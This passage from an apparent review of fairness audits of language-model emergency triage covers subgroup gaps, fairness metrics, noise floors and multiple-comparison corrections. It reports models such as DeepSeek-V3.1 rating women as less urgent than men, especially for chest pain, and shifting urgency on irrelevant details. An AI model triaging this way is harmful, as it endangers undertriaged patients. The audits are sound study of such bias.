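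| Black | 9 / 6 | 37 / 30 |
| Hispanic | 6 / 6 | 24 / 31 |
| Asian | 8 / 6 | 36 / 27 |
| English | 16 / 6 | 50 / 17 |
| Needs an interpreter | 13 / 6 | 31 / 60 |

The fine-tuned model undertriaged 3.4% of the White versions (12 cases), 2.3% of the Asian versions (8) and 1.7% of the Hispanic versions (6). With so few cases, this is weak evidence of a bias against White children. The p-value for the Hispanic–White comparison is between 0.03 and 0.24, depending on how many of the same children are in both counts. For the Asian–White comparison, it is at least 0.12. In the base model, by contrast, the Asian label lowered urgency slightly more often than the White label did.

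The models' urgency ratings also change when a case includes added lines that should not affect them. Adding that a child speaks English lowered the base model's rating in 50 cases, and adding a line about stable housing lowered it in 64. Perhaps an ordinary detail makes a case seem more routine. Aljohani and colleagues did not measure this effect with a neutral line, such as the child's favourite colour, so it's safer to compare one race label with another than to compare any label with the case that has no added line.

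Some of the other models were far less stable. The text-only version of MedGemma 27B changed its answer in 72% of the race and language versions, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 53%. Racial differences could be much larger in those two, but they are among the models without separate results for Hispanic and Asian patients.

### What a note about an interpreter leaves out

Language had the largest effect in the table. When the added line said that the family needed an interpreter, the base model gave 60 children (17.0%) a more urgent level, compared with 17 (4.8%) when it said they spoke English. Chance can't explain that difference. The fine-tuned model showed no similar effect.

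Real families who need an interpreter seem to fare worse. In *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025) found that, by their measure, the odds of undertriage were 1.6 times as high for families who preferred Spanish and 1.5 times as high for families who preferred another non-English language. Among adults, Joseph and colleagues found that people whose primary language wasn't English received less urgent levels for three of the five complaints.

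Language probably isn't the whole reason for the Hispanic gap in Joseph's data. About half of the Hispanic patients had English as their primary language, compared with 76% of Asian and 97% of White patients. If language were causing the Hispanic gap, the language gap should be the larger of the two, but for chest pain it was only 0.03 levels, compared with 0.13 for the Hispanic gap. However, neither comparison adjusts for the other, and a difference in age could hide part of the language effect.

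The models may have reacted sensibly to the note, since a child whose parents can't easily describe the symptoms is riskier to leave waiting. But Joseph and colleagues suspect that at the triage desk, using an interpreter takes up much of the few minutes available, so the nurse cuts the interview short or asks a relative to translate, and a detail such as pain spreading to the jaw never reaches the record. The audit can't reproduce this problem because it adds the line about an interpreter below a complete case written in fluent English.

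Even a model unaffected by the interpreter line could therefore undertriage these patients relative to their outcomes, because their notes would be poorer. To test this, researchers could have actors present the same illness to triage nurses, once in English and once through an interpreter, and give the model both sets of notes. A cheaper approximation would be to delete the details that an interrupted interview tends to miss.

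### Small groups and broad labels

Hispanic patients account for about 8% of the visits Coggan and colleagues analysed, and Asian patients for about 4%. Smaller datasets include very few patients from these groups to subdivide. *Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* covers 3,925 patients, including 96 Asian patients. Asian patients had the highest share at ESI 3, 72.9% compared with 60.4% overall, but that is 70 people instead of the 58 expected at the overall rate. Splitting the 96 by sex would leave about 48 in each group.

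This is a problem for studies that sort patients by recorded race, including EQUITRIAGE. Audits that change the race label can avoid it, because they can create an Asian version of any patient's case. Wang and colleagues, for example, had as many Asian versions as White ones. If changing the label moves about 8% of ratings by one level, around 1,600 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02 levels. The evidence from these audits is thin because they used few cases and concentrated on Black and White patients. Wang and colleagues, for instance, report their attempted corrections as changes in the Black–White gap.

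The labels are also a problem, and more cases wouldn't fix them. Hispanic ethnicity isn't a race, and many Hispanic people are also White or Black, but MIMIC-IV-ED has one field for both race and ethnicity. Coggan and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether patients recorded as White or Black were also Hispanic. Joseph and colleagues had separate answers for race and ethnicity, but counted patients as Hispanic only if they also reported being White. A Black Dominican woman would be counted as Black in Joseph's study and could be counted as either Black or Hispanic in Coggan's, depending on which was recorded. Replacing "White" with "Hispanic" in a vignette has the same flaw, since the Hispanic patient may also be White.

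"Asian" is at least as broad. It can mean a Boston-born software engineer of Indian descent or an elderly Vietnamese refugee who speaks no English, and a model may associate different illnesses with each. Coggan and colleagues knew the specific origin, such as Korean or Chinese, of only a minority of patients, and they warn that the broad category may hide differences. None of the audits covered here tested these narrower labels.

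The audit by Lee and colleagues gives an idea of what merging can hide, because it kept Asian patients apart from Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, whom many studies combine. In GPT-4o-mini, the average level was 2.75 for White women, 2.71 for Asian women and 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women. Merging the last two in the proportions found in MIMIC-IV-ED, where Asian patients outnumber Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients by 40 to one, gives 2.70. The merged group would look almost the same as White women, and the group with the largest gap in the audit would disappear. Weighting the two equally gives 2.55, which would suggest that Asian women get much more urgency than White women, when the difference is 0.05. (The true gaps may be smaller, since these averages seem to leave out most of the patients.)

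### Women and men separately

Lee and colleagues are also the only ones who stated both race and sex in every version and reported all the combinations. They tested seven models with a standard prompt and four of them again with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which makes 11 settings. Comparing each group with White patients of the same sex gives these counts:

| Patients | More urgent than White | Same | Less urgent than White |
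|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic women | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Hispanic men | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Asian men | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Many of these differences are close to zero, and results from two settings of the same model aren't independent. Still, if the models shared a tendency to undertriage Hispanic or Asian women relative to White women, the last column should have the largest numbers in the first two rows. The largest disadvantage for either group of women is 0.08 of a triage level, for Asian women in GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning.

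The only well-supported disadvantage for Hispanic and Asian women is relative to men. In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to rate them below men, as it did White women. None of these audits gave DeepSeek-V3.1 cases that state the patient's race, so they can't show whether it would rate a Hispanic woman below a White woman with the same chart.

The only sign of a disadvantage for Hispanic men is in the Veterans Administration data on human triage. In Lee's audit, they were rated as more urgent than White men in most settings. Asian men were rated nearly the same as White men, with differences ranging from 0.28 of a level more urgent to 0.12 of a level less urgent. A particular model could still undertriage Asian men relative to White men, but the differences have no shared direction across models that would suggest which one.

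## How can an overall fairness figure hide differences between subgroups?

Most overall fairness figures are averages over patients. An average can hide a gap when another group has the opposite gap or when the gap affects few patients. Some figures ignore most changes in urgency, or measure something other than whether identical patients get identical treatment. EQUITRIAGE has examples of all four problems. All five models passed its main group-level test, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which lowered urgency for the female version of a case about twice as often as for the male version.

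### Opposite gaps cancel

Here are invented undertriage rates, judged by what later happened to the patients. The four groups are the same size:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Asian patients | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Both races | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The model undertriages Asian women twice as often as Asian men or White women, but an evaluation that compared women with men, and then White with Asian patients, would find equal rates both times.

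*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the most extreme case, in which a population is split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier gives a favourable label to every Black man and every White woman but to nobody else. Half of each sex and half of each race get the label, but no Black woman does. The example shows that a classifier can be fair on each attribute separately and still be unfair on their combinations.

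Fairness gerrymandering is named after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, but it can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making classifiers fair often equalise results across single attributes but leave substantial gaps between groups that combine attributes.

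The gaps cancel exactly only when the groups are of suitable sizes. If White and Asian patients were in the same proportions as in MIMIC-IV-ED, 58.6% to 4.4%, the rates in the table would average 10.7% for women and 19.3% for men. The comparison by sex would then show a large gap against men, which is correct for White patients, but among Asian patients the gap is against women.

Opposite effects on different subgroups have nearly cancelled out in tests of language models. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), a general benchmark with no triage cases, added a race to test cases about gender. In one comparison, adding "White" lowered a Gemini model's score by 0.069 and adding "Black" raised it by 0.073. The average change is 0.002, which would look like no effect.

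### Small groups carry little weight

Suppose a model undertriages women ten percentage points more often than men, but only in a group that makes up 5% of patients. If it undertriages women and men equally often in all other groups, and every group has the same mix of women and men, the overall gap is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points, which few readers would worry about.

The best-known real example comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that label a face as female or male. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the percentage of faces each system got wrong:

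| Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker-skinned | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The single-attribute rows show that Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned faces, but they hide that nearly all of those errors were on women. Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men.

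The overall error rates in the top row depend heavily on whose photographs are in the test. Buolamwini and Gebru found that IJB-A, a US government benchmark, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. Applying Microsoft's four subgroup error rates to that mix lowers its overall error from 6.3% to 2.2%, even though the error rate for each subgroup stays the same. The overall errors of Face++ and IBM would fall to 3.3% and 5.1%.

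Alamoudi and colleagues give an example closer to triage, with invented figures for 550 patients who need urgent care. The model recognises 90% of the White patients from the least deprived areas and 69% of the minority-ethnic patients from the most deprived areas. They suggest investigating any subgroup below 80%, but the overall figure is 83%, which would not prompt an investigation. Splitting the patients by ethnicity alone gives 87% and 74%, a gap of 13 points. Splitting them by both ethnicity and deprivation gives a gap of 21 points between the best and worst groups.

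### A near-even ratio made of uneven parts

Ratios also average over groups, but with less obvious weights. Let f be the number of flips against the woman in one stratum and m the number against the man. The overall F/M ratio is the sum of the f's divided by the sum of the m's, which can also be written as a weighted mean:

F/M = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here r is a stratum's own ratio, f/m, and w is its share of all flips against men.

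Young and Matthews class GPT-4.1-Nano, with its overall ratio of 1.11, as near parity. These are its approximate flip counts by age, worked out from the published rates:

| Age | Flips against the woman | Flips against the man | F/M ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 160 | 199 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 45–64 | 152 | 131 | 1.16 | 0.30 |
| 65 and over | 176 | 105 | 1.68 | 0.24 |

The weighted mean is 0.46 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 1.16 + 0.24 × 1.68 = 1.12, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Among the oldest patients, there are 71 more flips against women than against men. In the youngest band, there are 39 more against men, which offsets more than half of that difference.

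Patients aged 65 and over make up about 32% of the pairs but get only 24% of the weight. Any stratum's weight in the ratio depends on how often the model disadvantages men there, so among strata with the same number of flips, those worst for women get the least weight.

### Chest pain

DeepSeek-V3.1's chest pain results show the same effect more strongly. The model flipped 91 times against the woman and 10 times against the man, a ratio of 9.10, compared with 2.15 overall. The 95% interval is wide, from about 4.7 to 17.5, because only ten flips went against the man, but its lower end is still more than twice the overall ratio.

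Across all complaints, DeepSeek had about 766 flips against women and 356 against men. Chest pain accounts for 10 of the flips against men, so its weight in the overall ratio is 10/356, or 3%, although Young and Matthews balanced the sample so that chest pain cases make up roughly an eighth of the pairs. Removing all of them would lower the overall ratio only from 2.15 to 1.95.

The flip rate would not have revealed the problem either. If chest pain accounts for an eighth of the pairs, its 101 flips amount to a rate of about 8.6%, below DeepSeek's 12.0% average. An audit that reported only flip rates by complaint would make chest pain look safer than average.

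Splitting the patients by race or age would not reveal the difference either. DeepSeek's highest ratios in those breakdowns are only 2.79 and 2.90, because every group pools chest pain with all the other complaints. For a patient who may be having a heart attack, the relevant comparison is by complaint.

The complaints that need checking aren't obvious in advance. Before running the models, Young and Matthews predicted that chest pain and psychiatric complaints would show the largest gaps. They were right about chest pain, where Gemini-3-Flash also had its highest ratio, 4.83. But the psychiatric ratios were 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini, each below that model's overall ratio. Abdominal pain, which they had not singled out, had a ratio of 2.41 in DeepSeek.

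### What the demographic parity difference leaves out

Young and Matthews chose the demographic parity difference (DPD) as their primary measure:

DPD = | P(ESI ≤ 2 given female) − P(ESI ≤ 2 given male) |

They decided beforehand that a gap below 0.05, or five percentage points, would be acceptable.

Four of the ten invented pairs used to introduce the flip rate were flips, giving a rate of 40%. One of these flips, between ESI 3 and ESI 4, does not affect the DPD because neither version is at ESI 1 or 2. The other three cross the cut-off, two against the woman and one against the man. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, leaving a net difference of one pair in ten and a DPD of 0.10.

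A flip between ESI 1 and ESI 2 also leaves the DPD unchanged, because both levels are on the same side of the cut-off. A model could give every critically ill man ESI 1 and every equally ill woman ESI 2, and the DPD would be zero.

The table puts three measures on a common scale, per thousand pairs. It assumes that the published DPD covers both versions of every case, which seems likely:

| Model | Flips | Flips against women minus flips against men | DPD |
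|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 120 | 44 | 24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 117 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 99 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 127 | −5 | 2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 438 | −18 | 7 |

Nemotron has the widest discrepancy. It flipped on about 4,090 pairs, but its DPD of 0.007 is equivalent to a net difference of only about 65. A hospital that saw only the DPD wouldn't know about those flips, which could be responses to gender or random instability.

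The cut-off is only part of the reason. Most of Nemotron's flips cancel before the cut-off has any effect, because the model disadvantages men and women almost equally often. The cut-off matters more for DeepSeek, whose flips disadvantage women more often than men. The surplus is 44 per thousand pairs, but only 24 per thousand appear as a difference in ESI 1 and 2 assignments. For Gemini, the DPD is slightly larger than the surplus, so its flips elsewhere on the scale must disadvantage men slightly more often than women.

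Young and Matthews noticed the problem during a pilot. They had planned to judge corrections by whether they lowered the DPD, but Gemini and Nemotron already had acceptable DPDs without any correction, so they switched to the flip rate and the F/M ratio before testing the other three models.

The DPD also has the weighting problem. A model could give ESI 1 or 2 to every Asian man and no Asian woman, and treat all other women and men equally. If each racial group had equal numbers of women and men, the DPD would equal the Asian share of patients, 0.044, which is within the acceptable range.

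### A biased model with a small calibration gap

The last measure compares patients by outcome. For each ESI level k that the model assigns, it takes the admission rates of women and men at that level, and reports the largest difference:

Calibration gap = max over k of | P(admitted given ESI = k, female) − P(admitted given ESI = k, male) |

Young and Matthews counted transfers and deaths as admissions and set 0.03 as the acceptable limit. DeepSeek has the strongest bias against women of the five models, yet its calibration gap is 0.013, tied with Gemini's for the smallest:

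| Level assigned by DeepSeek | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 | 78% | 78% |
| ESI 2 | 58% | 57% |
| ESI 3 | 43% | 43% |
| ESI 4 | 20% | 20% |
| ESI 5 | 9% | 8% |

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 1,000 patients get ESI 3 in both versions, and the hospital admitted 430 of them. Another 100 patients get ESI 3 only in the female version, more than twice the 46 who get it only in the male version. If the hospital admitted half of each of these smaller groups, the admission rate at ESI 3 is 43.6% (480 of 1,100) for the female versions and 43.3% (453 of 1,046) for the male versions, a calibration gap of 0.003.

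The gap between women and men is tiny because most of the patients in the two groups are the same people. Young and Matthews took each vignette's outcome from the hospital stay it came from, so the female and male versions of a case share one outcome. Their calculation appears to include both versions. The published rates for women and men are closer together than those of two separate samples of this size would usually be, even with a perfectly fair model. DeepSeek gave both versions the same triage level in 88% of pairs, and those pairs contribute identical outcomes to both sides of the comparison.

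If the calibration gap was calculated that way, it was almost certain to be small, so DeepSeek's gap of 0.013 is weak evidence that the model is fair. The ranking of the models supports this. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral have almost no overall lean towards either sex, but they have the largest calibration gaps, at 0.025 and 0.026.

A more informative calculation would use only the original records, comparing real women with real men. Even then, a model could be well calibrated and still rate a woman as less urgent than a man with the same notes. Suppose the hospital admits 57% of the men and 43% of the women who share a given set of notes. A model that assigned these men to ESI 2 and these women to ESI 3 would match DeepSeek's admission rates at both levels, but it would fail every counterfactual test on those notes. Whether those ratings are medically justified depends on why the admission rates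 differ. The women may really be less ill, or doctors may be less ready to admit them, and the calibration gap doesn't show which.

### Chouldechova's theorem

Young and Matthews call DeepSeek's combination of results "Chouldechova-style", after a theorem that arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a score some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

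Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings were not in conflict, and that the second made some imbalance in errors unavoidable. Four quantities are linked by one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In triage, p is the share of a group that needs admission, and PPV is the share of patients rated urgent who need it. FPR is the share of patients not needing admission whom the model rates urgent. FNR is the share of patients needing admission whom it doesn't rate urgent, which is undertriage judged by outcome. If two groups have different p but the same PPV, their FPR and FNR can't both be the same. In the COMPAS data, p is the share of defendants who reoffended, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

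Here is an invented triage example with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Need admission | 400 | 300 |
| Rated urgent and need admission | 180 | 210 |
| Rated urgent but don't need admission | 120 | 140 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| FNR (undertriage) | 55% | 30% |

An urgent rating is equally reliable for older and younger patients, and the false alarm rates match, but the model misses 55% of the older patients who need admission and 30% of the younger ones. Equalising the miss rates would make either the reliability of urgent ratings or the false alarm rates unequal.

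This theorem doesn't apply to DeepSeek's results. It applies when the groups have different base rates, but the female and male versions in EQUITRIAGE describe the same patients, so their base rates are identical. The F/M ratio also isn't an error rate, because it doesn't involve outcomes. Mathematically, DeepSeek could have had both a small calibration gap and an F/M ratio of 1.0. Young and Matthews acknowledge that the theorem concerns groups rather than individual pairs, and they use its name for a family of similar results.

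In both cases, a model can satisfy one reasonable definition of fairness and fail another. The theorem itself is relevant when an evaluation compares real groups with different admission rates, such as age bands. If an evaluation reports that a triage model's urgent ratings are equally reliable for old and young patients, the undertriage rates for the two groups probably differ, and it should report those too.

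### Checking every combination

Kearns and colleagues proposed testing all the subgroups that a set of attributes can define. For each subgroup, their test multiplies the subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. The model passes if this product never exceeds a chosen limit.

In the first table above, each of the four groups is a quarter of the patients and differs from the average by 5 points, so its share multiplied by its difference is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. A limit of 0.01 would flag these differences, which cancel out in both single-attribute comparisons.

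However, multiplying by group size brings back the weighting problem. Asian women account for roughly 2.4% of eligible stays in MIMIC-IV-ED, so even if a model undertriaged them 20 percentage points more often than average, the product would be only 0.0048. Kearns and colleagues included group size because a sample contains too few members of a very small group to estimate its rate well. That reason is statistically sound, but passing the test doesn't show that small groups are safe. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example in which treatment appears fair by the subgroup measure, but sparse subgroups leave a gap of 40 points on a single attribute.

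Measures based on ratios have the opposite weakness. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a size-weighted measure and a ratio-based one to the same answers, from questions where the models mostly declined to choose. The size-weighted measure was close to zero, meaning almost no disparity, while the ratio-based one was often infinite. Favourable answers were so rare that some groups had hardly any, and a ratio has no upper limit as its denominator approaches zero. A triage audit could have the same problem with ESI 1, which Gemini assigned to only 1.6% of cases.

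The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five racial categories and three age bands define 71 groups, counting those defined by only one or two of these attributes. Adding eight types of complaint makes 647. Kearns and colleagues proved that with many attributes, finding the worst-treated subgroup can be computationally intractable, though standard learning algorithms often manage it in practice. A computer can check 647 groups in moments, so the problem for triage is having too few patients in each group.

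Testing more groups can also produce larger gaps through arithmetic alone. The rate for women is an average of the rates for White women, Asian women and so on, so the largest gap between combined groups can never be smaller than the gap between women and men. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined two published models, one that predicts bleeding in people taking a common type of antidepressant and one that predicts stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The gaps were larger between combined groups than between single-attribute groups, but most were about the size expected if group membership were random.

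## How can a real subgroup difference be told from chance?

A subgroup difference is credible if it exceeds the model's own random variation, survives a correction for the number of subgroups examined, and recurs in new cases. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women in EQUITRIAGE meets the first two criteria, as does the growth of the gap with age in Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-Nano. The differences between racial groups are no larger than chance would produce. None of the audits covered here has tested whether these findings recur in new cases.

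### The largest of many ratios

A serious objection to reporting results for every subgroup is that, with enough of them, one will always look alarming by chance. Suppose DeepSeek had the same bias in every kind of patient, with a true F/M ratio of 2.15. Splitting its results by eight complaints and three age bands would leave about 47 flips in each of 24 cells. By luck alone, the highest of the 24 ratios would typically be about 4.0 and the lowest about 1.2. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model is nearly fair to one group and dangerous to another.

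Young and Matthews split their results by race, age, complaint and recorded ESI level, which gives 21 ratios for each model and 105 in all. Even if the 95% intervals were calculated perfectly, about five of the 105 would not contain the true ratio.

The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups also grows with the number of groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate in decisions such as hiring and triage, says of its own results that auditors have to adjust this gap for the number of groups before they read it as bias. If random error is the same size for every group, the gap expected from chance is 2.9 times as large with twelve groups as with two. Lee and colleagues highlighted the largest gap among twelve combinations of race and sex, so chance contributed more to that figure than it would to a comparison chosen in advance.

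The objection is much weaker when researchers named the subgroup beforehand, as Young and Matthews did with chest pain. They made no such prediction about Hispanic patients. Auditors who want to explore freely can search half of their cases for striking subgroups, then test only those subgroups on the other half.

### Changed answers to unchanged text

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor for a series of medical decisions. They ran 16 invented cases through a hosted model, identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times each without changing anything between runs. The model worked through each case in stages, from triage to discharge paperwork, and the researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the patient got ESI 1 or 2. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so six decisions in each of 16 cases gave 4,320 comparisons. The two runs differed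 in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

The rate varied widely around that average. It was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care, about 7.6% for assigning ESI 1 or 2, and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the noise came entirely from the other 21. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. An auditor therefore can't use a floor measured on a different model.

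Setting the temperature to 0 removed all the variation in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which ran on a commercial service, 2.3% of the comparisons still differed. Such services process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests affects the rounding in the model's calculations. When two answers are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the model gives. A hospital that runs its model above temperature 0 should expect more variation. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore treats a floor measured at 0 as the variation that remains in the most favourable setting.

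A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily noise can pass for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Submitting the original description again changed 5 of 24. (The researchers had accidentally reworded one prompt, which affected both counts, so they draw no conclusion about bias from either.)

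Comparing the flip rate with the noise floor seems the obvious next step, but it is a weak test. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + δ²

where δ is the difference between the two versions in the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model rates the man in a borderline case as urgent in 50% of runs and the otherwise identical woman in 40%. Two runs of the man's text disagree 50% of the time and two runs of the woman's 48%, an average of 49%. The flip rate between the man and the woman is 49% + 0.1², or 50%. A bias of ten percentage points has raised the flip rate by one.

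The direction of the flips is far more informative. In 1,000 such cases, about 300 flips would go against the woman and 200 against the man. If gender had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of flips, here about 22. The difference of 100 is more than four times that. McNemar's test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, uses this comparison. It can still miss a bias that favours women in some cases and men in others, because those flips cancel out.

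### Identical pairs in EQUITRIAGE

Young and Matthews ran a version of this noise test on all five of their models, apparently without intending to. They made a "blind" version of every vignette as a possible remedy for bias, deleting the line with the patient's name, age and gender and replacing any remaining pronouns with "they". This made the two texts in each pair identical, so any flips between them were noise.

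| Model | Flip rate, gender swapped | Flip rate, identical texts | F/M ratio, gender swapped | F/M ratio, identical texts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 (0.71–2.20) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 (0.82–1.18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 (0.89–1.13) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 (0.84–1.04) |
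| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |

Young and Matthews concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender because all five exceeded their 5% limit for random variation. But that limit was far too high for Gemini and far too low for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, whose flip rates provide no evidence that gender matters.

The direction of DeepSeek's flips is evidence of a real difference. The model produced 1,122 flips when the gender changed. If they had all been noise, the difference between flips against women and flips against men would have had a standard deviation of about 33. The actual difference was 410, and with identical texts the ratio was exactly even. The flip rate was almost unchanged despite this bias because, by the formula above, a bias of 44 flips per thousand, spread evenly over all cases, would raise it by only about 0.2 percentage points.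 Gemini's surplus of about 160 flips against women is also too large for chance, at nearly five standard deviations.

The blind texts are an imperfect measure of the noise in the full vignettes. Nemotron changed its answer more often between identical blind texts than between full vignettes with the gender swapped, so removing the patient line probably made its answers less stable. DeepSeek's noise floor on full vignettes may be slightly lower than 11.9%, because swapping one woman's name for another changed only 9.9% of its answers. If so, gender could have a small effect on its flip rate. Sending the unaltered vignettes to the same service twice would measure the noise directly.

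The gap between 0.5% and 11.7% shows that Gemini responds to the changed words, but a model might respond to any change of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore included a control that changes the patient's eye colour, an irrelevant detail. If changing eye colour altered as many triage levels as changing gender did, the flip rate would be evidence that the model is sensitive to wording in general rather than biased.

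One noise floor per model isn't enough either. DeepSeek's flips for chest pain split 91 to 10 against women, which would almost never happen if both directions were equally likely. Yet its flip rate for chest pain, about 8.6%, is below its overall floor, so the flips would look like noise.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Young and Matthews used it for their 20 comparisons between models, with a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, but they didn't test the differences between subgroups.

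Those differences can be tested from the published rates. For each model, one test asks whether the F/M ratio could be the same in all four racial groups, and another whether it could be the same in all three age bands. That makes ten tests, sorted here from the smallest p-value to the largest:

| Rank | Test | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini, age | below 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
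| 2 | GPT-4.1-Nano, age | below 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | DeepSeek, age | about 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Nemotron, age | about 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Mistral, age | about 0.26 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | DeepSeek, race | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7–10 | Other four models, race | 0.53 to 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying its rank by 0.05 and dividing by the number of tests. It finds the lowest row in the table whose p-value is within its limit, then accepts that result and all those above it. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, so it misses fewer real ones. Both methods accept the same two results, the age patterns in Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano. DeepSeek's middle-age peak fails both, although a p-value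 of 0.012 would have passed Benjamini–Hochberg. The racial differences fail even without a correction.

No correction can fix a comparison between groups that also differ in some other way. Vohra and Ravikiran found this problem in their own name-based audit. When they reworded the instructions for rating job applications, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43, a gap much too large to be due to chance. But their schedule had assigned the Black names to weaker applications. Once they distributed the applications evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names. Comparisons between racial groups in EQUITRIAGE have a similar weakness because each group contains different patients.

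### How many patients it would take

DeepSeek's F/M ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients and 2.14 for White patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the 5% threshold, an audit needs the difference to be 2.8 standard errors. (That is 1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.)

On the logarithmic scale, the difference is ln(2.79/2.14) = 0.265, so the standard error can be at most 0.265/2.8 = 0.095 and the variance at most 0.095² = 0.0090. The roughly 5,480 White pairs had 429 flips against women and 201 against men, which contribute 1/429 + 1/201 = 0.0073 to the variance. This leaves about 0.0017 for the Hispanic pairs. At DeepSeek's flip rate and ratio for Hispanic patients, n pairs contribute about 35.5/n, so the audit would need about 21,000 Hispanic pairs, compared with the roughly 760 in EQUITRIAGE.

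MIMIC-IV-ED has enough Hispanic stays for that, but adding only Hispanic cases would be inefficient because most of the remaining uncertainty would then come from the White sample. Equal groups of about 8,400 pairs would be just as effective with fewer pairs in total. If the researchers used every eligible White stay, about 4,000 Hispanic pairs would be enough.

The difference between Asian and White patients is harder to detect this way because the measured ratio for Asian patients, 2.47, is closer to the ratio for White patients. Detecting it would take about 14,600 of the 17,900 eligible Asian stays, even with every White stay included.

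As subgroups get narrower, the database soon runs short of records. About 8% of eligible stays are for chest pain. If that share is the same in every group, there are around 2,500 such stays by Hispanic patients and 1,400 by Asian patients. At DeepSeek's flip rate for chest pain, a measured ratio of 9.1 would have a 95% interval of about 5.8 to 14.2 for Hispanic patients and 5.0 to 16.4 for Asian patients. Even an audit of every record could easily miss a substantial difference between the two groups.

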